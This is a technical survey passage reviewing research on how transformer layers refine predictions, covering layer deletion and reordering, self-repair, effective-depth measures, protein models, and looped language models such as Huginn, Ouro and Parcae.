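Back-patching supports one part of the refinement picture and weakens another. An early layer can often use a vector from a later one, which suggests that the two share enough of a coordinate system for this to work. But if later layers could do the same work as earlier ones, sending the vector back should rarely help. A likely reason it does help is that the fact needed for the second step is available only in layers that the vector has already passed. Using extra layers for harder questions might avoid the problem, but Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models do this.

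A model could also solve the problem by storing a fact in two places, one for use in the first step and one for use in the second. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests this by measuring how many two-step questions transformers of different sizes can learn. Both the amount they could learn and how well they generalised supported the hypothesis that they have to learn each fact twice to answer without writing out the intermediate answer. When the models did write it out, learning each fact once was enough. The written answer becomes part of the input, so the second step can start again from the first layer.

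## Skipping, swapping and erasing layers

If a layer only makes a small correction to an existing estimate, a trained model should work almost as well without it. Researchers have tested this by deleting layers, changing their order and overwriting token vectors partway through the network. These interventions show what the rest of the model depends on, which we can't learn from a lens or a probe alone.

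### What deletion and swapping test

Suppose two neighbouring layers add $F$ and then $G$. Compared with the normal result, deleting the first layer loses

$$F(h) + \big[G(h + F(h)) - G(h)\big].$$

The first term is what the deleted layer would have added. The bracket is the change in the next layer's update, which now starts from a different input. If the layers swap places instead, the difference from the normal result is

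$$\big[G(h + F(h)) - G(h)\big] - \big[F(h + G(h)) - F(h)\big].$$

Both layers still contribute after a swap, so any change in the output depends only on how they affect each other. A layer can therefore be indispensable and still be safe to swap with its neighbour.

The four claims imply different results for these tests. Additivity guarantees only that a vector can bypass a deleted layer, and doesn't limit the damage. If layers take small steps in stable coordinates, deleting one leaves the next with nearly its usual input, so the damage should be small unless that next layer is very sensitive. If every layer improves the prediction a little, deleting one should lose about one layer's worth of improvement. If layers are interchangeable, swapping them should do little damage, and a copy of one layer should work in place of its neighbour.

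### Early results

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of adjacent layers. They tested the altered models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Except when the change was near the first or last layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Swaps did less harm than deletions, as we would expect if the layers contribute separately to the sum.

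Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token. Without the first layer, all later layers receive a kind of vector that did not occur in training. The last layers make large updates, and few or no layers remain after them to compensate for an error.

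Lad and colleagues propose four stages. In the first, detokenization, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and joins the pieces of a word or name. In the second, feature engineering, layers build up features of the text. In the third, prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the layers, many neurons raise the probabilities of particular words. In the last, residual sharpening, neurons that lower the probabilities of particular words outnumber those that raise them. This resembles Greff and colleagues' account of ResNets, in which layers refine within a stage and the task changes between stages, except that Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy.

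The middle boundary is the least certain. Lad and colleagues place it there partly because the logit lens shows almost no progress towards the final prediction in the first half of the layers. But the logit lens decodes early vectors in Pythia poorly, and the tuned lens extracts better predictions from them. Some of the sudden progress that follows may therefore come from the vectors shifting into coordinates that the logit lens can decode.

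In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole blocks of layers from seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output vectors had the smallest angle between them. They then fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the damage, a step they call healing. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after they removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

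The removed half of Llama 2 was still doing something, because the loss on ordinary text, which is what training minimises, rose steadily with every removal, even after healing. A multiple-choice score can hide a lot of this damage, since the model only has to rate the right letter above three others. Gromov and colleagues had also selected the layers that turned the vector least. They then tried simply removing the deepest layers, apart from the last one. This quickly ruined both the exam scores and the loss before healing, but after healing it worked about as well as choosing layers by angle. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the join and doesn't teach the model anything new. But fine-tuning on at least 164 million tokens could also have taught the remaining layers to do some of what the removed ones did.

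### Reordering the middle

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the middle layers in several ways without any fine-tuning, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. They liken the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. Running the middle layers in random order did less damage than running them in reverse, and both did less damage than skipping them. The layers therefore still contribute something useful when they run out of order, which is good evidence that the middle layers share a coordinate system.

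Sun and colleagues also gave $M$ middle layers the same input and averaged the results. Because each layer's output includes its input, the average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(h + F_i(h)\big) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h).$$

One parallel pass therefore moves the vector by only one average update, while the normal network adds $M$ updates. Running the layers in parallel still worked better than skipping them. Feeding the result back through the same parallel layers improved it further, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that the vector needs about $M$ repeats to move the normal distance. If that is the main reason, the total movement matters more than the order of the layers.

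Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most damage, even more than leaving them out. Sun and colleagues conclude that the layers perform different functions, but the copies could also have done great damage simply by overshooting. Sixteen updates of length 10 at right angles to each other move a vector by 40, while sixteen identical updates move it by 160. The last block of Jastrzębski and colleagues' ResNet overshot in this way when they repeated it without scaling. Whatever the cause, a middle layer can't replace its neighbours unchanged, even though the middle layers can be reordered.

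Mathematics is the main exception to this tolerance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama 2 7B got much worse when its middle layers ran in parallel, although its other scores declined gradually. Llama 2 70B's GSM8K score fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning is more sensitive to layer order, while Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The two teams disagree about HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Gromov and colleagues count it as reasoning and found that scores fell as soon as they removed layers, while Sun and colleagues use it as an example of a task that needs little reasoning and tolerates reordering.

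Maths problems are also fragile because the model has to write out a solution, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, only about 37% of solutions would avoid one. To test whether long answers were the problem, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU too, and accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. This counts against length alone as the explanation, but a wrong digit does more damage to a calculation than loose wording does to an exam answer.

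### How the layers of Llama 3.1 70B depend on each other

Csordás and colleagues measured not only final scores but also how each layer affects the others. In Llama 3.1 70B, updates in the first half of the network are fairly long relative to the stream. Their relative length drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. The cosine between the update and the stream starts near zero in the first layer, is mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative until about the middle of the network, and positive after that. Csordás and colleagues interpret the change from negative to positive as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them.

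The drop in length is good evidence that late layers take smaller steps. The cosine is harder to interpret because a few large components can dominate it. Also, an update that only lengthened the stream would have a cosine of 1 without changing the prediction.

For the main experiment, Csordás and colleagues ran each text twice, the second time without layer $s$. Write $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ for the normal update of a later layer $l$, and $\bar u_l$ for its update in the second run. The effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ is

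$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar u_l\|}{\|u_l\|}.$$

A value of 0 means the later layer's update is unchanged, and a value of 1 means the change has the same length as the update itself. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only in rare cases.

Skipping an early layer substantially changed many later updates. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less and had almost no effect on later positions in the text, but it affected the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers builds on earlier results, while the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

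The logit lens supports this division. Near the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final one starts to fall, and the overlap between their top five words starts to rise. These measurements have the same weakness as Lad and colleagues' stage boundary, since the lens may fail on earlier vectors. But the lengths, cosines and skipping results don't depend on a lens, and they change at a similar depth.

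The late layers seem to refine the prediction by improving it in small steps, not by correcting each other's errors. If they corrected each other's errors, their updates should change when one layer is missing, but the late updates hardly changed. Suppose that each of five late layers adds 1 to the logit of "stone", whatever the others do. The decoded prediction improves at every layer, but if one layer is missing, the other four still add 4. This is closer to Veit and colleagues' ensemble than to the iterative estimation that Greff and colleagues described.

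Because these values are maxima, the low ones are more convincing than the high ones. A low maximum means that no position in any of the prompts showed a large effect, whereas a single unusual token can produce a high maximum. But with only ten GSM8K prompts, even a low maximum doesn't rule out a mechanism that the model uses mainly for other kinds of text.

To find direct connections between layers, Csordás and colleagues also removed one layer's update from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread through the layers in between. Most pairs of layers hardly interact in the resulting maps, but some interact strongly, and these are not always close together. For effects on later positions, the strong pairs are few and scattered, as we would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads. Some layers therefore depend directly on specific earlier ones, even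 in a network that tolerates the deletion of most individual layers.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before, longer problems should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

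They set $e_l$ to a layer's effect on either the updates or the predictions at later positions. They applied the score to MATH, a set of maths problems sorted by difficulty, and to MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a known number of facts in sequence. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of steps, and the score didn't rise as either increased.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. An average can stay the same while the range of important layers widens. The score is 40 if layers 30 to 50 matter equally, and it is also 40 if layers 20 to 60 do, although that range has almost twice as many layers. The score also omits a layer's effect on the prediction at the same position. If a model completes the last step at the position where it writes the answer, the layers involved may contribute almost nothing to later positions. And if a model can't answer a four-step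 question in one pass, we shouldn't expect it to use more layers for that question than for a two-step one.

Csordás and colleagues also studied single problems, using a test they call residual erasure. They replaced one token's vector at one layer with the average vector for that layer, and measured the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. A small change means the model no longer needs that token's own information beyond that depth. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network and very little afterwards. Numbers used in later steps didn't stay important for longer, and a method based on gradients gave the same result. The results were less clear for a two-step factual question.

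Erasure at an earlier position can show when other positions have finished reading from it, but not when the network has processed what they read. For example, attention could copy all the numbers to the answer position by the middle of the network, and the later layers could still combine them there. The skipping experiments make this less likely for Llama, since its late layers depend little on each other.

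Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic didn't change much. Csordás and colleagues at first saw larger effects from the late layers, but on individual problems these effects appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

In their last test, Csordás and colleagues compared models of different depth by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted a layer halfway through the large one. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

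However, we would see a similar pattern if both models started by representing the current token and gradually changed to representing the next one, even if the large model also computed something new. Any new computation would be in the part of the vectors that the maps failed to predict, and that part can be small and still matter. The team looked for this pattern in only one pair of models. It also found that depth predicts benchmark scores across 132 open models, even after accounting for width, so the extra layers do seem to improve performance.

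### Effective depth depends on the definition

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these observations into numbers. They define effective depth as the layer where the model stops composing features and starts refining its output, and they locate it in three ways. One is the layer where the cosine between update and stream changes from negative to positive. Another is the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where more than 30% of the lens's top five words match the model's. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, the results as a share of total depth were:

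| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top words match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Measured by the cosine, the share is about the same at every model size. This supports Csordás and colleagues' view that larger models stretch the same pattern over more layers. Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase in the share for harder tasks, from HellaSwag to competition maths, or for models trained to write long chains of reasoning. These models seem to gain from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation for each token.

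But the share of layers devoted to refinement depends heavily on how refinement is defined. In the 32B model, it is 27% by the cosine measure and 5% by the matching-words measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are also somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the transition falls at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 20 on HellaSwag by the KL measure. A small shift related to difficulty could therefore easily go unnoticed.

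In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) use another definition that gives a much lower number, for a reason that has little to do with what layers compute. They measure how similar the stream is at different depths, using a score between 0 and 1 that compares how the vectors of many texts are arranged. Their effective depth is equivalent to one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself, which scores 1. It is 1 if the stream never changes and equals the number of layers $L$ if all pairs of different layers have similarity 0.

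Now suppose that every layer adds something completely new, unrelated to all other updates and of the same size. The stream after layer 20 contains 20 updates, and after layer 21 it contains the same 20 and one more. The similarity between layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, is then $l/m$, or 0.95 for these two. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of

$$\frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. A 32-layer network whose layers all did entirely different work would therefore have an effective depth of 1.94. Gahtan and colleagues found values between 1.15 and 2.30 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested were below the formula's value, mainly because real updates are correlated with each other. They warn against concluding from such numbers that models waste their depth. The warning also applies to the high cosines between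 neighbouring layers that other studies treat as evidence of redundancy.

### The same tests on protein models

The division into two halves might be specific to text or to next-token prediction. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on 26 transformers from seven families that model proteins. Most of these predict hidden amino acids from both sides rather than from left to right, so measuring the effect on "later positions" doesn't directly apply to them. Using 40 proteins, the team instead skipped a layer at randomly selected positions and measured the effect on hidden amino acids elsewhere in the sequence.

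In most of the models, skipping late layers again had little effect on other positions, and the difference between early and late layers was usually clearer in larger models. Tuned-lens predictions also moved gradually towards the final prediction. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on human language or on next-token prediction.

Two families differ from the rest. In ESM3, which handles both the sequence of a protein and its three-dimensional structure, the weakest layers are near the start. The model's ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly improves over the first 60% of the network. Over the same stretch, its vectors for sequence and structure are very similar, and Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring the two into a common form. In ProGen3, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token, the difference between early and late layers doesn't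 grow with model size.

Csordás and colleagues found an exception among language models too. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier positions. They accumulate information until around layer 40, where the model starts to combine it across positions. So the layers that depend most on each other can come late in a network, and the second half doesn't always only refine.

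### Redundancy, self-repair and correction

If deleting a layer does little damage, the layer may have been redundant because its information exists elsewhere in the network, or later layers may have made up for the loss through self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (answer: "baseball"). They applied the unembedding to the output of every attention and feed-forward block to measure how much each block added to the logit of the model's top word. They then replaced one attention block's output with its outputs from other prompts and measured the contributions of all later blocks again.

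For most prompts and blocks, the logit fell by less than the missing block had contributed. If later blocks had depended on the missing output or carried on as before, it would have fallen by at least that much. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, attention in one later layer contributed much more than before, while attention elsewhere hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top word's logit, also lowered it less. Suppose the missing block had added 3 to the logit of "baseball". If a later attention block now adds 1.5 more and the feed-forward blocks subtract 0.5 less, the logit falls by only 1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also studies this effect.

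Some models are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and could teach it to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout makes GPT-2 more tolerant of deletions than Pythia, although GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer.

Whether self-repair supports refinement depends on its form. A general process of error correction should involve many later layers, each removing part of the remaining error. The extra contribution from a single attention block looks more like a specific backup. The feed-forward blocks behave more like error correction, since they lower a word's logit less when the word has less support. These changes need not conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late updates hardly change when a layer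 is skipped, because the two teams measured different things. A change that is small relative to the whole update can still have a large effect on one word's logit.

Layers also counteract each other in unmodified models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, updates from neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about $-0.2$, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. If the two updates are equally long, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added. Updates from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

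The pattern comes from training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of the training steps, began to appear by 21%, and strengthened from then on. Patrawala and colleagues' interventions also showed that a layer cancels more when the previous layer's update is larger. They propose that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

This is correction in a more literal sense than most of the evidence for refinement shows, but it doesn't fit a steadily improving estimate. Part of each update lasts for only one layer, so a vector taken from the middle of the network contains material that the next layer is about to remove. Such corrections also can't be the general reason that models tolerate deletion, because Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of them in GPT-2, whose layers tolerate deletion and swapping well. Repeating the swaps in Llama 3 would be a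 useful test, because a layer that runs before its neighbour can't cancel what the neighbour has yet to add.

### Where two-step recall fits

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that models use extra depth to combine intermediate results. This conflicts less than it first appears to with tracing experiments, which have shown that a model computed Texas before Austin and that replacing an intermediate fact changes the answer.

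One reason is that in Biran and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, both the intermediate name and the answer first appeared, on average, in the first half of the network. The skipping experiments also show layers building on each other there. The model can compose two facts in that half and use the remaining layers to adjust probabilities.

The depth score measures whether problems with more steps shift the computation towards later layers. A model could look up facts in the same fixed stretch of layers for every question, and that stretch may be long enough for two dependent lookups but not for four. Such a model would combine facts in a fixed order, but its depth score would be the same for short and long questions.

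Deletion tests on ordinary text are even less likely to detect such computations. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, most of which probably don't require a chain of facts. Worse predictions on the few that do would barely affect the average.

The evidence from sums is harder to reconcile with the view that the second half of the layers only refines the prediction. In Claude Opus 4.5, the final result of a three-step sum ranked first in the Jacobian lens only in the last layers, after the intermediate results. This evidence comes from a different model than Llama, and a lens can show a result later than the model computes it. But Csordás and colleagues' conclusion about arithmetic in Llama also rests on few problems. A more direct test of whether late layers calculate or only adjust the probabilities would be to skip them at the answer position, on sums where a lens has located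 each intermediate result.

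## Models trained to test the picture

The late layers of a trained model may make small corrections because of the architecture, the training objective or the training text. We can't determine which by measuring that model, because one training run combined all three. Researchers can separate these causes by training new models that differ in a single respect. For example, they can force all layers to be identical, or change which tokens the model has to predict, and see whether the model gets better or worse.

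### One block, applied many times

A looped model applies the same layers several times, so its layers are interchangeable from one loop to the next. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared weights between layers in image networks, the networks kept only some of the benefit of depth, but recent language models share weights on a much larger scale.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters called Huginn-0125. Two ordinary layers $P$ first turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. A core block $R$ of four layers then repeatedly updates a state $s$, which starts as random noise, and two final layers $C$ turn the last state into a prediction:

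$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r).$$

With $r = 32$ loops, a token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model has only eight.

The core block receives $e$ again in every loop. To see why this helps, suppose the state is a single number and the rule is $s_i = \tfrac12 s_{i-1} + e$. If $e = 3$, the state approaches 6 from any starting value. Starting from 0, for example, it goes through 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Without $e$, the rule $s_i = \tfrac12 s_{i-1}$ shrinks every state toward 0, regardless of the input. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which also needs the data at every step.

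Ouro, a family of looped models by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, does without re-injection. It passes the embeddings through its whole stack of layers four times. Its training loss includes the prediction after every loop:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss after loop $t$ and $p_t$ is a learned probability of stopping there. The entropy $H(p)$ keeps the model from always choosing the last loop. Geiping and colleagues get a similar effect by drawing the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32. An ordinary transformer has to predict well only after its last layer. If a looped model's prediction improves from loop to loop, its training asked for that, so the improvement tells us little about what ordinary training produces.

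A loop does not guarantee refinement either. The first two attempts to train Huginn at full scale failed. In the first, the vectors at all positions became nearly identical, because each pass through the block mixed the tokens further. This resembles the collapse in the clustering theorems. In the second, the model learned not to use the incoming state, and its perplexity was the same after 1 loop as after 32. Rearranging the normalisation steps and lowering the learning rate solved both problems.

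### Quality against the number of loops

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro with up to eight loops, twice as many as in training. The "Thinking" version also learned to write out long solutions.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU (%) | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench (%) | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
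| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 (%) | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 39.0 |

The second loop brings by far the largest gain. Beyond the four loops used in training, the exam scores decline slowly, while scores on the two sets of competition problems collapse. A procedure that kept correcting its errors would at worst stop improving. The drop may be steeper on the competition problems because they require long written solutions.

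Other looped models level off instead of declining. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained models of 140 and 370 million parameters with different average numbers of loops $\mu$. When they varied the number of loops $T$ after training, the loss followed

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT/\mu},$$

where $L_\infty$, $Z$ and $z$ are fitted constants, and $L_\infty$ depends on the training. Each loop removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, as we would expect from a converging correction, and the gains run out near $T = \mu$.

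Because $\mu$ is in the exponent, a model trained with an average of 12 loops needs six loops to close the gap as far as a model trained with an average of four does in two. The amount of correction per loop therefore depends on how many loops the model had available in training. Larger ordinary models seem to stretch one pattern over more layers in a similar way.

Looped models perform better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters, but they also use more computation. Parcae scored 28.4 on a collection of benchmarks called Core, against 25.5 for an ordinary transformer, when both had 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data. Parcae runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so each token passes through about 3.3 times as many layers as it would without the loop.

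Prairie and colleagues also compared models at equal computation, so models with more loops were trained on less text. A looped model had the lowest loss at each compute budget, but the Core scores were mixed. With 370 million parameters, the looped model scored lower at the smallest budget (15.2 against 16.8), tied at the middle one and scored higher at the largest (20.1 against 18.1). The looped and unlooped models had the same number of parameters, so these results don't show whether a larger model without loops would use the computation better.

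Loops also take extra time and memory when the model is in use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop is another full pass through the block, and that a standard implementation stores separate attention keys and values for every loop. Once Ouro has read the prompt, it can keep only the last loop's keys and values. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems stayed at 78.9% when it did this, but fell to 18.7% when it kept only the first loop's. Earlier loops can apparently use vectors from the last one, which is good evidence that the loops share a coordinate system. But sharing the vectors while the model read the prompt lowered the score by more than 10 points, so vectors from different loops are not fully interchangeable.

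### Fixed points and cycles

If each loop corrects an estimate, the changes should shrink until the state stops moving, which is called a fixed point. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four models by measuring, on 256 GSM8K problems, how far the vectors after each loop were from those after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model with a loop added after its original training settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

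Geiping and colleagues found that the states of some tokens in Huginn circle around a point, for example at the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, and those of others drift steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starts, so they are not an effect of the initial noise. Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point instead.

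Even when the loop as a whole has settled, its layers haven't stopped moving the vector. Suppose that a block of $k$ plain residual layers returns the vector to where it started. The updates within one loop then have to cancel:

$$F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_k = 0.$$

In a loop of four layers, the first three could each add an update of length 10, and the fourth could remove all three. The vector would be the same at the end of each loop, even though it made a large circuit within the loop. Blayney and colleagues proved that each layer in a settled loop has its own fixed point, and they observed such cycles in the models that converge.

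They also found that each loop tends to repeat what an ordinary model does over its whole depth. For example, they measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. Within a single loop of Ouro, this evenness rises and falls much as it does from the first to the last layer of a Llama model. Parcae's loop resembles the same architecture trained with a single pass. Huginn, however, resembles no known ordinary model, which the team attributes to Huginn's repeated normalisation of the stream.

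The predictions inside a loop don't improve steadily either. When Blayney and colleagues decoded Ouro with the logit lens on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell in the early layers of each later loop and recovered towards the end. The lens could be inaccurate at those early layers, as it is in many ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues think the early layers move the vector out of the form that the unembedding reads, so that the loop can work on it again. Under either explanation, the predictions improve from one loop to the next but not at each layer. This is close to Greff and colleagues' original idea that the unit of analysis has to be a stretch of layers, although here several layers together make one correction.

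### Where the plain sum breaks down

Whether a loop settles depends largely on how it carries the old state forward. Prairie and colleagues write the update as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains the transformer layers' contributions. If $A$ is the identity, the old state stays at full strength, as in the ordinary residual stream. If the spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, the old state fades. At a factor of 0.5, ten loops reduce an old contribution to about 0.1%.

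If we ignore $\mathcal{R}$, the state can settle only if the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. This is a drastic simplification, because most of the interesting computation happens in $\mathcal{R}$, but it matched the training results. Runs in which the state exploded had learned a radius of at least 1, while runs that converged had stayed below 1. Parcae therefore restricts $A$ to a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1.

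Blayney and colleagues tested the condition by replacing $A$ in a 140-million-parameter Parcae with a single number $\rho$. They trained with 8 loops on average and at most 16, and changed little else. When they then ran more loops than in training, perplexity stayed steady with $\rho = 0.25$. With $\rho = 1$, the stream kept growing, the attention patterns drifted away from those seen in training, and perplexity rose.

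Because only $\rho$ differed, this is the strongest evidence here on what the plain sum does. The sum is an obstacle when the same layers have to work at any depth, but not when the number of layers is fixed, since the later layers can then adapt to the stream length they always receive.

The state's direction seemed to converge in the same team's untrained models with pre-normalisation and no re-injection, but only because the residual stream kept growing, as it does in ordinary models.

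The state may converge to a wrong answer, and once it stops changing, additional loops can't carry out more steps of a calculation. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence helps or restricts reasoning.

### Do harder problems benefit from more loops?

Geiping and colleagues found that the number of useful loops varies by task. Without examples in the prompt, Huginn's accuracy on the ARC Challenge questions stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops. With one example it rose until about 20 loops, and with 25 to 50 examples until about 32. The questions were the same each time, so the extra loops seem to help the model use more context.

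Their comparison between tasks is less clear. They describe HellaSwag, an easier test, as close to its peak after 8 loops, but their results table gives 45% after 8, 49% after 16 and 65% after 32. The last row may use a different scoring rule.

They also let the model stop at each token once its prediction had almost stopped changing, with a KL divergence below 0.0005 between successive loops. It stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took about 3.5 loops more on moral scenarios. People would probably not rank the difficulty of these subjects that way. A prediction can settle early because the problem is easy or because the model can't get any further with it.

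As a baseline, Geiping and colleagues trained a version of Huginn with a single pass through the core block. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems under strict scoring and the single-pass model solved 1.8%. They conclude that loops help most on harder tasks. Their other results don't support this, since the looped model led by 7.2 points on ARC-Easy but only 2.2 on the harder ARC Challenge. Part of the looped model's lead may also come from the far greater computation used to train it.

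Zhu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with small models trained on modular arithmetic. The model reads an expression such as $(5 \times 7) + 4$ and has to output the result modulo 23, here 16, without writing any intermediate steps. They varied the maximum number of operations and tested on expressions of that length. The first four models in this table all apply 12 layers per token:

| Separate layers × loops | 10 operations (%) | 16 operations (%) | 24 operations (%) |
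|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |

On the longest expressions, three layers looped four times did far better than 12 separate layers, with a quarter as many layers to store. The 12-layer model could have implemented the same solution by repeating the three layers' weights four times, but training didn't find that solution within the same budget.

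A likely reason is that separate layers each have to learn the multiplication table, while a looped layer learns it once and can use it at any depth. Ordinary transformers seem to have the same difficulty with two-step questions, for which they have to store facts twice. But looping doesn't increase how much a model can memorise. When trained on invented biographies, models with and without loops both memorised about 2 bits per parameter.

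This success supports the idea that layers are interchangeable more than the idea that they refine an estimate. In the example, one loop could multiply to get 12 and a later one could add 4. Those would be separate steps of a calculation, not corrections to one estimate. Accuracy alone can't confirm that the loops work this way, because a model can also get right answers through shortcuts.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found such shortcuts in a different kind of model. It has only three layers and gets its extra computation by producing six additional vectors before it answers. Its task is to update a number repeatedly by the rule

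$$s_t = s_{t-1} x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

The intermediate results could be decoded from the additional vectors when there were two or three steps, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two could. This is possible because an input of $x_t = 10$ leaves only five possible values for $s_t$, which erases most of the information about earlier steps. With a prime modulus, where no nonzero input destroys information, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to decode. Extra iterations therefore don't ensure that a model works through every step.

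### Can one layer replace six?

Balef and colleagues trained three small models to classify the rows of a table from labelled examples. One had six separate layers, one had a single layer applied once, and one had a single layer applied up to six times. The model that applied its layer once did clearly worse than the others. The looped model almost matched the six-layer model on two collections of datasets, with the same computation and about 20% of the parameters.

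Balef and colleagues conclude that depth in these models serves mainly to repeat computation. Yet in their tests on six existing tabular models, swapping layers generally hurt performance, and more than it does in language models. Skipping an early layer hurt most, while repeating a layer helped slightly in two of the models. So identical layers can solve this kind of task, but ordinary training still gives layers different roles. The small looped model also performed well below the best tabular models, and it is uncertain whether a single repeated layer could match them.

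### Training objective and depth

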